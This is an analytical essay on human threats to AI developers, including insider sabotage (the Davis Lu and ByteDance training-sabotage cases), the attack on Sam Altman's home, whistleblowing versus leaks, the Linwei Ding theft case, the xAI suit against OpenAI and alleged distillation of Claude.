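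The finding on predispositions is the least useful for prevention, because many harmless people would have at least one. The examples include addiction, arrests, harassment complaints, bullying, personality conflicts, poor hygiene and even seizure disorders. If one in five employees at a company of 1,000 fits some part of this list, and one of the 1,000 will eventually commit sabotage, the list picks out 200 people, at least 199 of them harmless.

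Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, writing that findings from such comparisons "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases of the same kind. They describe how a workplace dispute can escalate, and the loops are more useful for understanding that than the percentages.

### The critical path

In 2015 Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers published a broader account, *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, in the CIA's journal. They describe a path to a hostile act in which a person has certain predispositions, comes under stress, behaves in ways that worry others, and meets with a poor response from the organisation. The risk grows as these four factors accumulate, although most people who have some of them never do any harm.

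The elements are much the same as those in CERT's account. Moore and colleagues thank Shaw as a collaborator on their model, so the agreement between the two accounts is weak evidence that either is right.

CERT's model and the critical path differ mainly in scope. CERT's model is about sabotage, and disgruntlement drives almost every step of it. The critical path also covers espionage, theft and leaks, and the stress in it can come from debt or a divorce, so a person can go through every stage without feeling wronged by the employer. The critical path is therefore more useful to a team worried about theft of model weights, but less informative about grievance.

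The two models also treat the employer's conduct differently. In the critical path, a poor response by the employer is a separate stage, which includes ignoring the signs, investigating badly, and dismissing someone abruptly without considering what he might do next. CERT puts harsh sanctions in one loop and inattention in another. The critical path is easier to use as a checklist for one employee who is causing concern, while CERT's loops better show a manager how an apparently sensible response could backfire.

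### Davis Lu

One recent criminal case follows CERT's steps closely. Davis Lu, a software developer, had worked since November 2007 at Eaton, a power management company that prosecutors identified only as a business with headquarters in Beachwood, Ohio. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to company systems, and he then began to sabotage them.

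By August 4, 2019, Lu's code was crashing servers and preventing colleagues from logging in. He also deleted colleagues' profiles, named one program after a Japanese word for destruction, and prepared another that would lock everybody out if the company disabled his account. The company disabled it on September 9, which triggered the program and affected thousands of users around the world.

A federal jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. On August 21, 2025, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, with restitution to be decided later. Prosecutors put the company's losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

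The department's two press releases differ on the final trigger. The Ohio prosecutors' release says the company dismissed Lu on September 9. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says the company placed him on leave that day and asked for his laptop. Leave seems more likely, since both releases say he worked there until October. The difference hardly affects the model, in which either suspension or dismissal can be a trigger.

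The public account lacks two of CERT's steps, visible misconduct and sanctions. Lu may have behaved normally, or prosecutors may have had no reason to mention his behaviour. The verdict does not establish his motive either, because the crime requires intent to cause damage but no particular motive. Still, the order of events and the program Lu built make revenge planned in advance by far the best explanation. Harming everyone else if he lost his position would bring him no money, and because he kept the program secret, it could not deter the company from removing him.

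At least eight months passed between the reorganisation and the lockout. If that is at all typical, an employer has time to notice and respond, but a few quiet weeks after a demotion don't mean the risk has passed.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case at an AI developer is much more contested. Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, interned at ByteDance from 2021 to August 2024. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), quotes a notice about his conduct that the company's disciplinary committee sent to all staff on November 5, 2024. According to the notice, he wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack the training runs of a research project because he was dissatisfied with how his team allocated resources.

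By then the story had spread on Chinese social media. Posts described an attack on 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported claims of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called such figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

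ByteDance at first left further discipline to the university. Company insiders cited by 凤凰网科技 say it changed its mind because Tian kept denying responsibility. They say he blamed another intern and complained to the police about the rumours. A Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on November 25, 2024. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal (2024), but legal experts cited by TechNode thought the sum matched the direct losses, including wasted computing power. Nine days after the court accepted the case, Tian won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for a method of generating images.

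The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about $69,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending on October 13, 2026. Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that Tian must also forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian, however, says the 500,000 yuan is itself the sum of his three years' wages and some legal costs.

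Tian has since founded an AI company, which has raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader did nothing when members complained. He said he therefore had a chatbot write a program to stop or stall the intern's work, used it about five times in roughly ten days, and never lacked GPUs himself. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, also quotes him as accepting the court's award and apologising to the company. Tian said he had never claimed to be blameless, only that he was not the villain the rumours described.

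Former colleagues soon circulated a long rebuttal, which three of them signed by name. They say the sabotage lasted about four months and hit two projects. The first, LlamaGen, was led by an intern and used at most 100 GPUs. In April 2024 ByteDance began to shift GPUs to Goku, a strategically important video-generation project, and the colleagues say the sabotage shifted to Goku too. The team spent May to July chasing intermittent faults. On July 30 a member happened to find altered code on one machine. Only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in to it. The colleagues also say Tian had been attending the meetings where the team tried to find the cause.

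Nobody outside the company can establish the scale of the damage. Tian's account is hard to trust because his admission contradicts the denials that the company and the press reported in 2024. His colleagues are not neutral either, since they lost months of work and want investors to reconsider funding him. ByteDance had reasons to understate the damage in public and overstate it in court.

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, running 100 GPUs for four months costs about $580,000. ByteDance claimed nearly twice that, so its claim probably covered more than LlamaGen's computing, such as work on Goku or staff time. At the same price, the rumoured $10 million would pay for 8,000 GPUs for 26 days. A loss that large seems unlikely, because ByteDance had every reason to ask for more but sued for about a ninth of that amount.

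The motive is also in dispute. "Dissatisfied with the allocation of resources" could describe anger at an unfair decision, which is grievance, or a wish for more chips, which is rivalry. Tian describes a grievance against a colleague, partly on behalf of others. According to 凤凰网科技, Tian told Bloomberg that it was a "vigilante act" to free computing power for other researchers. If the colleagues are right that the sabotage followed the GPUs from one project to another, rivalry becomes more plausible, although resentment of the favoured project would produce the same pattern. Records of who used the chips after each stoppage would help to distinguish the two motives. Grievance of some kind seems the most likely main motive, since both the company's account and Tian's involve it, though this is much less certain than in Lu's case.

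The case fits CERT's model poorly. The intern may have had unmet expectations about resources or how colleagues should behave. But no demotion, reprimand or visible anger beforehand appears in the accounts, and he went on working and publishing. A security team that watched only people the company had punished or dismissed would have had no reason to watch him.

It also weakens the general rule that sabotage is easier to notice than theft. A wiped server is obvious, but researchers who train large models expect some runs to fail for innocent reasons. The Goku team had to consider hardware, data, settings and training code as possible causes, and even a successful run after a fix did not prove that the fix had worked. Some sabotage at AI developers may therefore be mistaken for ordinary failures and never be recorded in a dataset.

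### What could create or ease grievance at an AI developer

The unmet expectations in Moore and colleagues' cases included poor pay or bonuses, missed promotions, reduced authority, limits on the use of company resources and bad relations with colleagues. All of these can arise at an AI developer, but the cases come from American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The ByteDance case is at least one example of a grievance over computing power at an AI developer. What follows about layoffs, credit, equity and high pay is conjecture.

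Disappointment over computing power could turn into a grievance for several reasons. A researcher often cannot test an idea without a large allocation of chips. Supply is limited, so teams can see that chips given to one are unavailable to the others, and a particular manager makes the decision and can be blamed for it. In an ordinary software company, a refused request for equipment might delay a project. At an AI developer, it could prevent the project altogether, and a competitor who publishes the same idea first could get the credit. Managers could ease resentment by explaining how they allocate chips and by letting researchers appeal to someone outside the team. If Tian's account is accurate, which is far from certain, a leader who had dealt with the original complaints might have prevented the sabotage, though that would not excuse him.

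*Layoffs* are probably less dangerous per person than dismissals for misconduct or poor work, because an employee who loses a job along with 200 others has less reason to feel singled out. Of the saboteurs in the 2005 study who were former employees or contractors, 48% had been fired and 7% laid off. These figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, since nobody knows how many people those employers fired or laid off in total. CERT's list of stressful events includes a lack of severance pay, so decent severance might help. A strong job market for AI researchers might help more, at least for those other developers want to hire.

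Credit for results matters more when a company keeps its best work secret. An engineer whose main achievement is an unpublished training method has no public record of it and depends on colleagues to acknowledge it. If the company credits someone else, he cannot easily correct the record. That could provoke a leak as well as sabotage, because a leak would show the world who did the work. The ByteDance case offers little support for this, since Tian's own research won a prize.

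High pay should reduce theft driven by financial need, but it may do little about grievance. In CERT's model, anger comes from the gap between what people expect and what they get, and getting more leads them to expect more. A researcher who earns $1 million and learns that a colleague of the same rank earns $3 million may feel more wronged than a technician who expected $90,000 and earns it. High pay also gives people more to lose, but that restrains only those who think about the consequences, and most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study apparently did not.

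*Equity* could either deter sabotage or motivate it. Employees typically receive shares over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave. An engineer who is still owed $1 million in shares has a strong reason not to harm the company. Dismissal removes that reason and gives him a $1 million loss to resent, just when CERT's cases suggest an attack is most likely. Letting departing staff keep part of what they are owed, on condition that they do no harm, would preserve some of the deterrent.

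The shares an aggrieved employee already owns would do very little to restrain him. Suppose he holds $2 million of stock in a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, and causes $10 million of damage. If the company's market value fell by that amount, his shares would lose about $13. Owning them gives him a reason to avoid a catastrophe for the company, but almost none to avoid sabotaging a colleague's training run.

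Moore and colleagues recommend clear rules that apply to everyone, regular reviews that keep expectations realistic, and help for troubled employees, such as counselling, before or instead of punishment. They acknowledge that their case data do not show whether any of this works. The measures are cheap and would improve most workplaces anyway, which is a decent reason to adopt them, but a developer should not count on them to stop someone like Lu.

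## Ideology and conscience: attacks and disclosures meant to serve a cause

Davis Lu and Tian Keyu both interfered with systems at companies where they worked, but someone who acts for a cause may have had no dealings with the target. An ideological motive is a wish to advance or defend a cause that the person thinks matters beyond their own interests, such as stopping a technology that might kill people. An employee who discloses secrets for the same reason is more likely to call that motive conscience, because keeping quiet would feel like taking part.

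### Cause, grievance, illness and protest

One way to tell ideology from grievance is to ask what would satisfy the person. An engineer who is furious about a missed promotion might calm down if given the promotion and an apology. No personal favour would satisfy someone who thinks a company's models endanger humanity. Many cases will be mixed. A safety researcher dismissed for objecting to a product release has both a cause and a grievance. Her former employer will probably attribute her actions to the grievance, while she will probably stress the cause because it sounds better.

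Mental illness may explain how a person came to believe something, or why he lost the restraint that stops most people who believe it from acting on it, but it is not itself a goal. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and wrote a long manifesto against industrial technology. A court-appointed psychiatrist diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia. The manifesto explains better than the diagnosis why his victims included a computer scientist at Yale and the owner of a computer shop.

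The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If belief matters most, attacks should become more common as more people come to fear AI. If illness matters most, the number of attacks depends more on how many people are in crisis, and AI companies will attract some of them for as long as AI is in the news. There are too few cases to tell which forecast is better.

Lawful protesters may share all of an attacker's beliefs. In September 2025 a man held a lawful hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that the company stop building more powerful AI. Members of the protest group Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Blocking a door can be a crime, but it isn't a serious incident because it involves no violence or theft and does not interrupt a training run.

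### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The best-documented ideological attack on an AI developer took place on April 10, 2026. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is accused of carrying it out. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations have not been tested at trial. Most of them come from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), which includes a sworn statement by an FBI agent who investigates domestic terrorism. The statement is a one-sided summary because the agent included only what was needed to justify an arrest.

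According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards said he told them he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

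The document had three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman. He also listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger he thought AI posed. The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he survived, he should take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college the same day.

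This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the accused man apparently wrote down his reasons in advance. Lu's motive has to be inferred from the program he built. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the accused man had worked for OpenAI, had a personal quarrel with Altman or stood to make money. But he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". This suggests he also cared how possible followers would see him, which is close to a wish for status.

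Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The relevant federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device. *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack* (Hayek, 2026) reports two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house.

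In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor for the district said his office would treat the attack as terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An attacker who wanted only to frighten companies could have an ideological motive and still not meet that test, so a count of AI-related terrorism might leave out some ideological attacks.

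Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he acted because of a mental health crisis, had no desire to harm anyone, and had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI (Newsday, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she also said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder to win a billionaire's support.

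The defence's claim that he wanted to harm nobody is hard to reconcile with the document, if he wrote it. The rest of its account is compatible with an ideological motive. If he had campaigned peacefully before he became ill, his belief explains why he chose Altman and the illness may explain why he turned to violence. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that the FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", but people with psychotic delusions can also plan carefully. It makes sense to classify the attack as having an ideological goal, with illness as a possible contributing cause.

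Police have also considered whether he had help. A young woman, still unidentified in June, phoned his San Francisco hotel on April 8 to request a late checkout for him. He spent that night in Redding, in northern California, for reasons the authorities have not explained, and checked back into the hotel on April 9. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises these details from the San Francisco Chronicle's reporting on police records. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since any friend might have made it. But an accomplice who shared his views would matter a great deal, because the document asked others to join him and named people to attack.

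On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In this case, which is separate from the federal one, the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

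A conviction might do little to deter others with the same motive, because someone who expects humanity to die out soon has less reason to fear prison.

### Two shootings in the same week

The attack on Altman's home came between two shootings that are easily grouped with it. On Monday, April 6, shortly before 1 a.m., somebody fired 13 rounds at the front door of Indianapolis city-county councillor Ron Gibson and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson's eight-year-old son was at home, and nobody was hurt, according to Mirror Indy. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", WFYI (2026) reported. When CBS News covered the case, police had not identified a suspect and the FBI was helping them.

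Judging by the note, the most likely reason for the shooting is opposition to data centers, but that opposition could have different motives. The shooter might object to AI in general, which would be ideology, or might live near a proposed site and worry about noise, electricity bills or house prices, which would be closer to grievance. Someone with another quarrel might also have left the note to mislead the police, though this is less likely. There is no suspect, so the motive is still unknown. The victim was a local politician, so the shooting does not count as an attack on an AI developer, but it does suggest that hostility to AI infrastructure can endanger people who have never worked for an AI company.

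On April 12, two days after the firebombing, someone in a car near Altman's home apparently fired a shot out of the window. Police traced the car through its licence plate, arrested two people in their twenties on suspicion of negligent discharge, and seized three guns from a house. Negligent discharge means firing a gun carelessly, so the arrests don't imply that they were aiming at anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was a target (Fox News, 2026).

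Some of the press had already attributed the incidents to opposition to AI. *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) presented both San Francisco incidents as criticism of AI turning violent. OpenAI's denial is good evidence that the headline was wrong, because the company had more reason than most to take the gunfire seriously.

Only one of that week's three incidents was an attack on an AI developer with a documented ideological motive. Another, a shooting at a politician's house, was probably about data centers, and the third, a gunshot, had no known connection to AI. The evidence therefore doesn't support counting all three as attacks by opponents of AI.

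### Other threats, and the lack of a count

In November 2025, before the firebombing, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after it received information that a man formerly associated with Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming employees. Police had also received an emergency call about threats near the offices. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. No attack followed, so the episode should be counted as a reported threat rather than attempted violence.

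Attacks on AI products are harder still to interpret. In June 2025, crowds protesting immigration raids in Los Angeles burned several Waymo driverless cars. The cars may have been convenient targets, or people may have disliked them because their cameras record the street. It would be a mistake to count the burnings as attacks on AI only because of who built the cars, since the choice of target doesn't establish the motive.

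There does not seem to be any systematic public count of threats and attacks against AI companies, their staff and their data centers. A list compiled from the news would miss cases that companies keep to themselves, as the insider datasets do. It would also include some events only because they happened near a famous person. A gunshot on a street where no chief executive lived, for example, would be unlikely to have made the national news. The missing cases matter more for estimating threats, and the extra ones matter more for estimating attacks, since a firebomb at an executive's home would be hard to keep quiet.

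Beliefs are a poor way to identify dangerous people in advance. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Moreno-Gama's document expressed much the same fear. A security team that treated this fear as a warning sign would be watching many of the developer's own safety researchers. Preparations for an attack, such as the list of names and addresses, the journey and the kerosene, are far better indicators.

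### Whistleblowing and harmful leaks

Coxon's resignation is not an incident, because resigning and publicly criticizing a company involves no violence, theft, disruption or trading. It may still embarrass the company, discourage recruits or even lower the share price. A resignation would become an incident if the departing researcher also published an unreleased training method.

A whistleblower discloses confidential information in order to expose wrongdoing or danger. Several conditions separate this from a harmful leak:

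- The information concerns a crime, a serious danger or a deception of the public. A disagreement over strategy is not enough.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe it is true, even if it later proves mistaken.
- The recipient can do something about the problem. A regulator or the company's board usually comes first, and the press or the public only if they fail to act or the danger is urgent.
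- The disclosure contains no more than the recipient needs.
- The person got the information through access they legitimately had, without breaking into systems or damaging them.

The law only partly follows these conditions. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, whatever their motive. It protects public disclosure mainly where earlier reports brought no proper response or the danger is imminent. The main US trade secrets statute is narrower. It gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who tells a reporter. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to appropriate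 people inside the company.

The list rightly omits motive, because a well-meant leak can do more harm than a spiteful one. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds that managers hid test results showing that a model helps people make biological weapons. If she gives the results to a regulator, the public benefits even if she mainly wants to humiliate her manager. Now suppose that a colleague, acting purely from conscience, publishes the model weights so that outsiders can check the danger. Anyone can then get the dangerous model, and no regulator can take it back.

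A company can exploit the same ambiguity by calling every disclosure sabotage. This can discredit employees who have found something seriously wrong, and others who see it happen may skip the protected reporting channels and go straight to the press.

### Tesla and Martin Tripp

A dispute at the carmaker Tesla shows how hard it can be to distinguish disclosure from sabotage. Martin Tripp joined its Nevada battery factory as a technician in October 2017. On June 4, 2018, Business Insider, with Tripp as its source, used internal documents to report that Tesla was wasting large quantities of raw material while making its Model 3 car. About two weeks later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, emailed staff that an employee had committed "quite extensive and damaging sabotage".

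Musk wrote that the employee's stated reason was a promotion he had not received. He also suggested that outsiders might be involved, and named short-sellers, oil companies and rival carmakers among those who wanted Tesla to fail. His email therefore raised grievance, indirect profit and rivalry as possible motives. Tripp said he had none of these motives. Tesla sued him on June 20.

| Question | Tesla's account | Tripp's account |
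|---|---|---|
| What did he do? | Hacked the factory's software, altered its code and sent gigabytes of data to outsiders | Gave a reporter true information; did not hack or tamper with anything |
| Why? | Anger at a missed promotion and at being moved to another role in May 2018 | Alarm about waste, overstated production figures and damaged battery cells in cars |
| Was the danger real? | No; no punctured cells went into cars | Yes; customers could be at risk |

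On the day it sued Tripp, Tesla told the local sheriff about a tip that he might attack the factory. The sheriff's office found no credible threat. In July, Tripp filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. He also brought a counterclaim against Tesla for defamation.

Tesla claimed $167 million in damages from Tripp. A federal judge rejected his counterclaim in September 2020, and late that year he settled, agreeing to pay $400,000 and admitting that he had unlawfully given confidential information to a reporter. The much smaller settlement probably reflects what a former technician could pay more than the harm to Tesla. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided whether he had altered any code.

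Tripp meets some of the conditions for whistleblowing but not others. Damaged batteries in cars would be a serious danger, and he may well have believed the danger was real. But he went to a reporter before the regulator, and much of what he disclosed concerned scrap and costs, which had little to do with safety. What he admitted can fairly be called an unlawful leak, but the claim of sabotage remains an allegation.

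His motive is less clear. His move to another role came less than three weeks before the article, which fits CERT's account of a trigger event, but an employee can resent his managers and also be right to worry about the batteries. His motive does not affect whether the case counts as a serious incident. Leaked figures on scrap are not core technology, so it would qualify only if Tesla proved that he had disrupted its systems.

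OpenAI had a smaller dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, reportedly for leaking. He later said on a podcast that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier given board members a memo warning that the company's defences against theft by foreign states were inadequate. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the dismissal. The memo, as he describes it, went to people who could act on it and meets the conditions well. The planning document exposed no wrongdoing, so sharing it was either ordinary scientific practice or a breach of confidence, depending on what was in it.

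## Rivalry: theft and sabotage on behalf of a competitor, a state or a career

Aschenbrenner's memo warned OpenAI's board about theft by foreign states. A state that steals a training method wants to catch up, but it may have no quarrel with the company and may never sell anything made with the method. Unlike grievance, rivalry can make a company a target because it is ahead or about to be, even if it has wronged nobody.

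### Who gains

A company that steals from or sabotages a rival usually hopes to profit indirectly, through later sales. A state may want some of those sales for its own industry, but it may also want a stronger army or less dependence on foreign technology. A researcher may want recognition as the first to find a result, or may want to rank above a colleague. The researcher's aims are nonmonetary, although a promotion can raise their pay.

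The person who carries out the theft or sabotage may want only the pay, as about half of the Americans in the Defense Department's spy database mainly did. The sponsor may have a motive other than money, so a security team that looks only at that person's finances will misjudge how much effort the sponsor is prepared to make.

### Taking and setting back

A rival can gain by stealing from the leader or by sabotaging its work. Most known cases involve theft, and its value and feasibility help explain why. If algorithms are still improving at the pace that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported, a developer one year behind could steal the methods it lacked and do as well as if it had three times as many chips. The RAND study's experts rated routes through people, such as careless talk and weak personnel procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

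Sabotaging a rival can benefit an attacker even if the attacker learns nothing. When the goal is to release first, delaying the leader by a month helps a follower as much as finishing its own work a month sooner. Suppose a leader needs 10 months to release a new kind of model and a follower needs 12. If the follower corrupts the leader's training run and delays it by three months, the follower releases first by a month without improving its own technology.

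The calculation changes when a third company is in the race.

| What the follower does | Leader | Third company | Follower | First to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | 11 months | 12 months | Leader |
| Steals a method that saves three months | 10 months | 11 months | 9 months | Follower |
| Sabotages the leader, costing it three months | 13 months | 11 months | 12 months | Third company |

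The follower still wins the race if it steals from the leader, but if it sabotages the leader instead, the third company wins. The saboteur takes all the legal risk and shares the benefit with every other competitor. This is probably one reason why sabotage between companies is rare in industries with several strong competitors, and frontier AI is such an industry.

Another reason is that a follower who learns from the leader needs the leader to keep working. A company that copies a competitor's methods every few months would lose its source of new methods if it wrecked the competitor's laboratory.

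Sabotage may also be more common than it seems. At ByteDance it apparently looked like a series of technical faults for months, and a competitor working from outside might never be found.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The most important criminal case about AI secrets so far began as a case about national rivalry and is, for now, about money. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024) alleges that he began taking files in May 2022. He copied text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which got them past Google's leak-detection software. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages.

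The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) that some of the chip designs were supposed to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, but Ding did not take them to either company.

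He stood to gain a job and then a business. About three weeks after the uploads began, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that the pay was about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. The salary, about $178,000 a year, was probably no more than Google paid him, so the shares were presumably the attraction. Investors heard that he owned 20% of the company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. A document about it mentioned his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

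Under the definitions used here, a salary offered for stolen know-how would be direct gain. The shares are closer to indirect profit, because they would be worth something only if the company won customers.

The main dispute at Ding's trial was whether he also meant to serve the Chinese state. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Courthouse News reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled earlier that a theft can count as economic espionage even if no foreign government sponsored it and the thief handed nothing over. The thief only has to have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

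The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) quotes Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched the international level. Prosecutors argued that he also meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

The espionage charges were difficult to prove because Ding finished uploading in the spring of 2023, while the evidence about state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued at a hearing that he could have had the plan as early as May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* (2026). Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. On August 20 he acquitted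 Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence merely suggested that Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

That reading seems right on the evidence reported. Someone applying for government money has good reason to write that he wants to help the country, whether or not he does. But an acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove the motive beyond reasonable doubt, so patriotism remains possible as a secondary motive. The theft would also have helped China's AI industry just as much if Ding had not intended to help China.

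On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had given it seed capital in return for a stake; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). Both governments still treat the case as a dispute between states, although the court has so far found only that Ding wanted a valuable company.

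### xAI, OpenAI and the people who moved between them

In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff to get xAI's source code and other secrets. xAI cited eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. It accused two of them of taking source code while talking to an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* (2026).

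Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not identified any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to try again. xAI asked for six months to investigate. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused it, reasoning that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

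The new version concentrated on one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed it on June 15, this time for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She also held that asking a new recruit about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

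xAI had also sued Li separately. The ruling for OpenAI did not decide whether Li took anything, and the allegations against him should be read as allegations. If they are true, he stood to gain a job at a competitor, and he had already done well out of xAI, which says he sold about $7 million of its shares before he left. A person in that position does not need to steal to pay the rent. He might copy files to be useful in the new job, to have a record of his own work, or because he regards the work as his.

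Rivalry among AI developers usually takes the form of hiring each other's staff, and most of this is legal. New employers pay more for people who bring know-how with them. Commenting on the February ruling on the website of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the commercial litigator Sarah Tishler said that xAI had to show that OpenAI actually received and used the secrets. That is difficult for an outsider to show even when it has happened. The dismissal therefore reflects what xAI could allege more than how often staff take secrets with them.

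A company can also use a lawsuit to hurt a rival. Musk co-founded OpenAI and has fought it in court for years. A suit that makes engineers nervous about moving to OpenAI would slow its hiring even if xAI lost. Lin made no finding that xAI had this aim. But a developer's accusation of theft against a competitor is weak evidence until a court has tested it, because the developer benefits if people believe it.

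### Copying a model by asking it questions

The same caution applies to the largest alleged theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude in order to improve their own models.

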